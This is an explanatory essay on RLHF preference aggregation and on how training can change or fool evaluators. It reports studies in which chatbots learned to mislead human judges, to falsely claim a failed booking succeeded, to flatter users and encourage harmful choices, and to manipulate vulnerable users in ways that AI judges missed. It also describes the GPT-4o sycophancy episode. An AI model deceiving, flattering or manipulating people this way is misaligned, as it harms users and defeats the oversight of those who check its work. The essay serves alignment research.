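Retesting can show that an annotator is inconsistent, but labels also conflict when consistent people want different things. Developers often treated these conflicts as errors that a majority vote would correct. *Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues (2024), was an early challenge to this practice. According to Wu, it found that preferences diverged in over 30% of examples and that the causes were systematic rather than random.

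Majority votes can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three annotators, Ann, Ben and Cara, compare replies to the user who has just lost her job. One reply explains unemployment benefits, one offers sympathy, and one lists what to do this week. They rank the replies as follows:

- Ann: benefits, sympathy, list
- Ben: sympathy, list, benefits
- Cara: list, benefits, sympathy

Ann and Cara prefer benefits to sympathy, Ann and Ben prefer sympathy to the list, and Ben and Cara prefer the list to benefits. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together the majorities form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet later formalized it.

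A Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score, as it does for any balanced cycle. Its average loss is 0.69, only slightly worse than the 0.64 for a model that predicted the two-to-one majorities exactly, so a developer watching the loss would probably not notice the cycle. Asking Ann, Ben and Cara again next week would not remove it.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell addressed a more general problem, which they called hidden context, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the annotator's identity, her circumstances, or what she means by "helpful". The model's input is only the prompt and the answers, so it averages over everything else.

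Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restate their main result for systems trained directly on labels, and say that similar conclusions hold for ordinary reward models. With enough data, the learned rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from the theory of voting:

Borda count of y = the average, over alternatives y′, of P(a random annotator prefers y to y′)

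The alternatives are the other answers the developer chose to show. An answer ranks high if it wins many comparisons, regardless of how much the voters cared.

Suppose nine in ten annotators don't have diabetes and slightly prefer a fasting plan without a medical warning. Each chooses it 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. The tenth has diabetes and almost always chooses the plan with the warning. The plan without the warning gets 0.9 × 73% = 66% of the labels, so the reward model scores it higher. But if the warning is worth 20 points to the person with diabetes, the plan with the warning is better by an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points across all annotators.

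Her labels can't show how much is at stake for her. If the warning were worth only 5 points to her, she would already choose it more than 99% of the time, so her labels would look almost the same if it were worth far more. Mixing her labels with everyone else's also hides that the people who want the warning are the people who need it.

Shirali and colleagues think a single system for everybody should usually maximise the average of people's rewards. They prove that, under some technical conditions, only a weighted sum of those rewards (plus a constant) gives a well-defined goal, and they see little reason to weight people unequally. Averaging requires comparing one person's reward with another's, but in their model the scale of each person's reward comes from how consistently that person chooses. An annotator who has strong preferences but labels carelessly would therefore look like a careful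 annotator with weak preferences. To average people's preferences properly, a developer would first have to separate weak preferences from noise.

Borda count can also favour an answer that few people like much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The rewards are:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
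|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. It wins only about 50.3% of labels against either alternative, so a modest random sample would often fail to rank it first. The example shows that even unlimited data can favour the option with the lowest average reward, but not that the effect is usually large.

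Borda count also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. In another example, two equally large groups disagree about two answers, and both groups rate a third answer between them. When the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives, the second answer wins, but at 4% the first one wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues found similar sensitivity when they used a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans about electric cars to estimate rewards for people of different political leanings. Survey answers are only a rough stand-in for preferences between chatbot replies, though.

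They prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels. If every label comes with another from the same person, a developer can partly correct for the differences between people. If every type of person labels every pair, he can learn the best single system directly from the labels, but only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. Otherwise he must train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more. All of these methods require a record of which labels came from the same person or type of person.

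### Weighting annotators by reliability

Most remedies for inconsistent labels assume something about why labels conflict. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a true preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. Their method starts with a guess at the true preferences, estimates how often each annotator reports them correctly, and uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the results stabilize. It then drops comparisons that it classifies as ties and gives the others more weight when reliable annotators agree.

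If five equally reliable annotators all choose the same answer, the comparison gets a weight of 0.88 under one setting of the method. If they split three to two, it gets 0.51. The split comparison therefore counts for more than half as much as the unanimous one, unless the method classifies it as a tie and drops it. On the MultiPref dataset, the share of ties was 12% under ordinary voting and 29% under this method.

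Huang and colleagues added the method to three ways of training directly on preferences and tested the resulting chatbots on automatic benchmarks. In one typical case, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.55% to 38.30%. Most results improved, though a few fell slightly. The researchers didn't ask people whether they preferred the new chatbots, and they didn't test a separate reward model.

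The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed labels as one person's, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. They report that ratings differed systematically between these stand-ins, but a stand-in can combine labels from many people. The method still improved most results on this dataset. Some of its benefit may therefore come from dropping or discounting contested pairs rather than from identifying reliable annotators.

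It is reasonable to assume a true preference when annotators are checking a dose, but risky when the minority knows something that the majority doesn't. If seven annotators approve dangerous fasting plans and three who have had eating disorders consistently object, the method will tend to rate the three as unreliable, because its only evidence of the truth is the annotators' labels. Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the system still learns in training to prefer whichever answer the summary ranks higher.

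### Models that allow cycles or several rankings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep cycles instead of treating them as errors. Their model describes each answer with a list of numbers rather than a single score. In the simplest version, answer A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and answer B has b₁ and b₂. The model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

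If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the second number can vary, each answer can be drawn as an arrow on a clock face. Three arrows of equal length pointing to 12, 8 and 4 form a cycle in which 12 beats 8, 8 beats 4, and 4 beats 12, all by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The new model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry results as no better than guessing, but the highest possible score for these models was about 67%, because any single ranking must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong.

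The model also scored 7.44 points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, when both used a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only 1.34 points higher with 8 billion. RewardBench doesn't test for cycles, so the improvement may come from representing each answer with more numbers.

Language models trained with the new preference model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but they also wrote longer answers. Their length-adjusted win rates were lower than those of models trained with Bradley–Terry in 10 of the 12 reported comparisons. A more flexible preference model can evidently leave a bias towards length in place or make it worse.

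Keeping a cycle also doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give. Zhang and colleagues train the system to do well against other versions of itself. If the cycle is perfectly balanced, this training would push the system towards giving each answer a third of the time. That could be a fair compromise between Ann, Ben and Cara, but if the cycle came from one tired annotator, it would preserve her mistakes.

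Another possibility is that the labels mix several rankings, each free of cycles. Chawla and colleagues fit a model in which every choice comes from one of a few Bradley–Terry rankings. They add a probability α that the choice is random:

P(A preferred to B under one ranking) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the formula for random flips with ε equal to α/2, since someone who guesses on 40% of comparisons mislabels 20% of all comparisons.

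They mostly studied the choices of seven language models, but they also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The main ranking, which accounted for 59% of the comparisons, prioritised saving children and pregnant women. A second, which accounted for 26%, prioritised people such as doctors and executives, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%.

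The model assigns rankings to individual comparisons rather than to people, so the 26% result could arise if 26% of people put status first or if everybody put status first 26% of the time. The two possibilities call for different responses, and the developer would need several choices from each person to tell them apart.

Answers that fit several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two American cities was larger, and most of the models' answers fitted several rankings, even though there is only one correct ranking by population. One model placed Denver third among 50 cities in two rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, but acknowledge that they haven't independently validated the rankings.

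### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A medium-length summary might have a narrow distribution because most people find it acceptable, while a long one might have a wide distribution because some people love it and others hate it. A cautious developer could then choose an answer that few people would find terrible. In the fasting example, that would favour including the warning even though most annotators would leave it out.

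This approach assumes that the labels reveal the spread. An even split on one pair can't show whether all the annotators are indifferent or half strongly prefer one answer and half the other. The model has to infer the difference from how each answer does against others and from an assumed shape for the distribution. Recording which labels come from the same person would give it direct evidence, because people with firm opinions repeat their choices.

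Even with an accurate distribution, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow. Avoiding the worst outcome makes sense for medical advice, where a bad answer can injure someone. Applying the same rule to jokes might keep a chatbot from being funny, because it would avoid anything that could offend someone.

### Whether a better noise model is enough

The most serious version of the standard view, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, accepts that annotators make random mistakes, share biases and disagree with each other, but holds that existing statistical methods can model all of this. A developer can give each annotator her own error rate and add terms for the difficulty of each comparison and for a bias towards length. On this view, if the errors have a pattern, a rich enough model should be able to learn it, and developers would not need to ask whether each label is a "genuine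 preference".

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these extensions exist, but argue that different kinds of faulty answer need different treatment. An answer that depends on the wording contains some information about what the annotator values, as long as the wording stays the same, while a random click contains none. They also note that inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, which a model of purely random error can't explain. But even if their measure of inconsistency didn't produce that pattern, a model with a separate leniency term for each annotator could represent it.

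A better reason to doubt that modelling is enough is that different explanations can predict the same labels. Suppose A receives 44% of the labels and B is longer. Perhaps a fifth of the labels went to B because of its length, and A won 55% of the rest on its merits. Or perhaps annotators made no errors, and 44% of them preferred A. A richer model could fit either explanation perfectly and still not show which is correct. Comparing many pairs would show that longer answers tend to win, but not whether they are better.

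To learn more, the developer could shorten B without removing any content and show the pair to new annotators. If A's share rises to 55%, length was influencing the original labels. He would still have to decide whether that influence was a mistake, because some users like length and take it as a sign of care, while for others it only adds reading.

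## What happens when training changes the evaluator

A developer who shortens an answer and shows it to new annotators assumes that the annotators' beliefs and values don't depend on the system he is testing. This assumption is reasonable for an afternoon of labelling, but less so when people talk to a system every day, rate its answers, and then talk to the version their ratings helped to train.

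Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for comments on each new draft and gives a thumbs up when she likes them. After a round of training, she approves of 80% of the comments, up from 60%. The developer can't tell from her ratings alone why approval rose. The comments may have improved, or the chatbot may have convinced her that a weak draft is nearly ready for a publisher. Months of praise may also have changed what she wants from a reader, so that she now dislikes the candour she used to ask for.

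This can happen without the chatbot planning it. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, whatever caused the ratings, and flattery may be easier to produce than a good interpretation of a novel.

### Whose preferences should count

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system takes an action a in situation s, which leads to a new situation s′, and one fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, and let the system's actions change it:

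reward = R_θ(s, a, s′), where (s, θ) changes to (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If a novelist comes to hold a false belief about her draft, θ changes, just as it does if her taste changes. Both changes alter her ratings, but anyone judging whether the influence was acceptable still has to tell them apart.

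In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and values each showing at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Preferences used for scoring | Theories shown twice | Theories shown three times |
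|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −200 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 0 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +200 | +300 |

A system that maximises the first row leaves Bob alone, and one that maximises the last row converts him. If each moment is scored by the preferences Bob has at that moment, two showings score the same as none, and a third makes converting him score higher. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no behaviour is best by every set of preferences Bob could come to have.

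They argue that ordinary RLHF for language models resembles the last row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble the middle row.

Bob's "initial" preferences are only the ones he had when someone measured them, so using them is less safe than it seems. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would steer him back to them if he began to have doubts. Initial preferences can also favour changing a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

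The paper compares eight objectives, and the other five have drawbacks too. One uses the preferences a person would have had without the system, so the system doesn't help her improve on them. Another forbids the system to change her preferences at all, which rules out most teaching and therapy. A third ignores the future, so the system has no reason to change her for later gain, but it may still change her by accident. The fourth treats one set of preferences as correct, and somebody has to choose that set. The last permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies.

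We can't tell from the numbers alone which objective is right. Bob's numbers also fit a child who fought every piano lesson and grew up to love playing, and in her case many people would side with the later preferences.

A developer also cannot avoid the problem by choosing how far ahead the system looks. Suppose the novelist gets 5 points of satisfaction a week from candid comments. Teaching her to want praise would take away 20 points once, after which she would get 6 points a week. Over ten weeks, she would get 50 points if she were left alone and 40 if she were changed. Over thirty weeks, she would get 150 if left alone and 160 if changed. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a permanent change makes people's average satisfaction higher than it could be without the change, a system that looks far enough ahead and counts satisfaction as it occurs will do best by changing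 them. But looking less far ahead encourages other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces trust later. Only a system with a longer view has a reason to avoid it.

In these toy cases, the researchers know everyone's preferences exactly. The cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count, so a developer may not need a perfect objective to build a tolerable assistant.

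### Wrong answers that win approval

The simplest way training can affect evaluators is by changing the answers they see until their usual checks stop working. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid both groups more for correct judgements.

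RLHF raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The table shows how often people misjudged an output and how often they approved a wrong one.

| Task and source of the training reward | Misjudged outputs, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
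| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up misjudging more than half the outputs, which is worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. So the flawed reward seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

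The time limit probably made the reading result worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people need about fifteen minutes to read. The judges had to rely on the model's argument for much of what they knew about the passage, and training had improved the arguments without improving the answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgements to train on, so they based the reward on automatic tests designed to imitate human checking. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

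The judges wanted correct answers throughout the experiment, so nothing in it suggests that their values changed. Instead, training caused the truth condition to fail. Researchers who relied on labels from the original model's outputs would have overestimated how well the same people could judge the trained model's outputs.

### Training on users' approval

A company that trains on its users' ratings gets free labels from people who know what they wanted, but the system can influence those people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

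The chatbot started out behaving almost entirely well, but when every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, it learned that behaviour within a few rounds of training. It learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, to agree with any political opinion, and to encourage drug use in people who wanted approval for it. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful and were simulated to be happier with the chatbot if they did it, so the chatbot learned to steer them towards it. Here the chatbot influences what the user does and how she feels about it when she gives her rating, whereas the booking case depends on her believing something false.

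The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations exploitable. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to treat them differently and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no exploitable users. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

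The researchers chose how the users gave feedback, and the exploitable users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people give it or whether their vulnerability is as easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users are exploitable, which seems right as long as something in the conversation identifies those users.

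A milder version happened in public the following year. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

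Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

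Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's evaluations measured sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI trusted the trial and released the update. Such trials measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs up, which the update had also trained the model to earn. The testers had a different standard in mind, but the trial was a poor check on that part of the training, because a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to pass.

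OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that added the user ratings alone. The episode shows that users can approve of a sycophantic model at first, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from their ratings.

### When training makes agreement more common

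Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model should make this problem worse. They study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct her. The best system under the drift penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of direct preference optimisation. If the starting model agrees with a share p of such users, the trained one agrees with

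p × m₁ / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀]

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the starting model agrees with 30% of mistaken users, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0. With the penalty β at 1, training raises agreement to 54%. Halving β raises it to 76%. Training adds much less agreement when the starting model rarely endorses false claims. If it had agreed with only 1% of mistaken users, training with β at 1 would have raised that to less than 3%.

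Average scores aren't always enough to predict whether training will increase or decrease agreement. Suppose corrections all score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times in ten and 4 once in ten, an average of 0.4. With a heavy penalty (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β = 1, it rises to 50%, because training now strongly favors the few agreeing answers that score 4. The same reward model can therefore look harmless under a heavy penalty and cause sycophancy under a lighter one.

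The bias itself has to come from the labels. Shapira and colleagues show that, for weak optimisation and when the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the bias depends on the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, rather than on how often they prefer it. In a set of ten pairs of answers, for example, 60% of annotators might prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs, but only 1% in the tenth, because it endorses a lethal dose. Agreeing answers would then win 54% of the labels, but the average log-odds would slightly favour corrections.

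Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share her mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that annotators were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because any misconception in the prompt is her own.

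To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers from an ordinary model. Selecting from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

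So these reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, which counts against a stronger claim about sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on preferences, and that no amount of preference data can remove it, because comparing two answers loses most of what an annotator cares about but preserves the link between agreement and apparent quality. The conclusion is right for additional labels with the same bias. But the loss of detail doesn't by itself determine which way the labels are biased, and annotators who know the right answer could favour corrections.

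Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The change is a penalty for agreeing with a user who is wrong. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and needs to know when the user is wrong. The developer can look up the answer to a factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, but can't look up whether the novelist's draft is ready.

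### Signs of influence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

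A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are conspiring against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

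A language model rated the potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 in the sample. The severe rates for the other two kinds were between 0.01% and 0.1%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

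The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%, but found none for value judgement distortion. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

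The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs.

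We should expect that difference if people can only mark down a harm they have noticed. Someone who regrets a message knows something went wrong, while someone who has accepted a false belief thinks the chatbot helped her. But the comparison is partly circular, because the classifier often relied on the regret to identify the regretted actions.

The higher ratings don't show that distortion caused the approval. People who want reassurance may be more generous with thumbs up, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss real conflicts in their lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, and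 they also rated its answers as better. The same answers changed people's intentions and earned more approval, which is close to the whole feedback loop.

Users' apparent liking for disempowering replies doesn't automatically lead a reward model to favour them, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change how often such replies appeared, so the reward model evidently neither favoured nor discouraged them.

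The study is a suggestive test of the truth condition, indicating that favourable ratings can coexist with false beliefs in ordinary use and on a large scale. It is a much weaker test of the agency condition. Someone can ask for a moral opinion and still weigh it carefully, and people have always asked friends to help word a difficult letter. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't in itself disempowering. To tell whether a user formed a judgement by her own reasoning and could still revise it, they would have needed to know how she came to hold it and what she thought later, but they had only one conversation at a time.

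The automated ratings add uncertainty that the published margins of error leave out. The classifier came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Undercounting is also possible, because an initial filter discarded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test.

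The classifier also had only the user's account. If a chatbot tells a woman that her partner is abusive, it may be encouraging a false belief or identifying a true one, and the transcript may not contain enough information to tell which. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. They found that disempowerment potential rose over the year to late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users, or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

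### Whether AI assistance makes evaluators more accurate

If evaluators approve wrong answers because they lack time or knowledge, an AI assistant could help with both. It could find the relevant paragraph in a long passage, run a program on unusual inputs, or look up a drug dose. The evaluator would still make the decision, using what the assistant found.

Akbir Khan and colleagues reported an encouraging result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Two language models argued for different answers, and a human judge who couldn't read the passage chose between them. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the passage, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges didn't have to rely entirely on the debaters'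 claims.

Wen and colleagues based one of their rewards on human judgements from that research, and training a model on it led people to approve 65% of its wrong answers. Each judge saw one argument, and nobody pointed out its flaws. The contrast suggests that an opponent and a way to check quotations matter more than how much explanation an evaluator receives.

More recent studies support this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues had people check the factual accuracy of AI outputs with help from an AI assistant. The help made them more accurate overall, but they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and were better at knowing when to trust it when it showed only search results and evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged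 claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from one adviser. Researchers could tell that accuracy had improved because all of these tasks had answers they could look up.

A sceptic can object that if developers train the assistant on people's ratings of how helpful its criticisms are, it may learn to write criticisms that only sound helpful. Evaluators would then need a second assistant to judge the first. They may also feel more certain, which would make their errors harder to notice.

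This regress stops wherever the assistance is easier to check than the answer. An evaluator may not be able to find a bug in 200 lines of code, but if the assistant claims that the program crashes when the input is zero, she can enter a zero and see. Developers can then reward the assistant for claims that turn out to be true, whether or not anyone liked them. The regress continues when the assistant tells her that a reply to a bereaved user is "subtly cold", because she can agree or disagree but has no similar test to run.

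An assistant also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. Suppose she misses half of all errors and the assistant misses a fifth. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a tenth. If the assistant misses only errors that she also misses, they still miss a fifth. An assistant that learned from the same kind of human feedback as the system under review could easily share its evaluators' blind spots. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on assistance hadn't tested it on errors that mislead people, which are the ones that matter here.

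Replacing the human evaluator with an AI judge doesn't avoid these problems. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI models, because such feedback needn't inherit annotators' biases. But the models that apply the rules have usually learned from human feedback. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed. In the disempowerment study, adding a phrase such as "but you know best" to the same advice sometimes changed the AI grader's verdict. A chatbot trained to satisfy that grader could learn to add such phrases without changing its advice.

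Assistance can therefore help considerably with the truth condition when the facts can be checked. It may not help with the agency condition, and could undermine it if evaluators start adopting the assistant's verdicts. Showing evaluators evidence without a verdict partly guards against this, though whoever selects the evidence still influences the result. If members of a representative panel used an assistant, it would matter who had chosen and trained it, just as it matters who briefs a jury.

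A developer can measure the benefit by planting answers with known errors among the ordinary ones and comparing how many of the errors evaluators catch with and without help. He should take the errors from the system's latest version, since evaluators who catch an early model's mistakes may miss a later model's. He can't plant a known error in a judgement about whether the novelist should have candour or encouragement. He could instead ask her which kind of comments she wants before she starts using the chatbot and again a year later. If her answer has changed, he will know that her ratings from the two dates measure different things, but he will still have to decide which to use.
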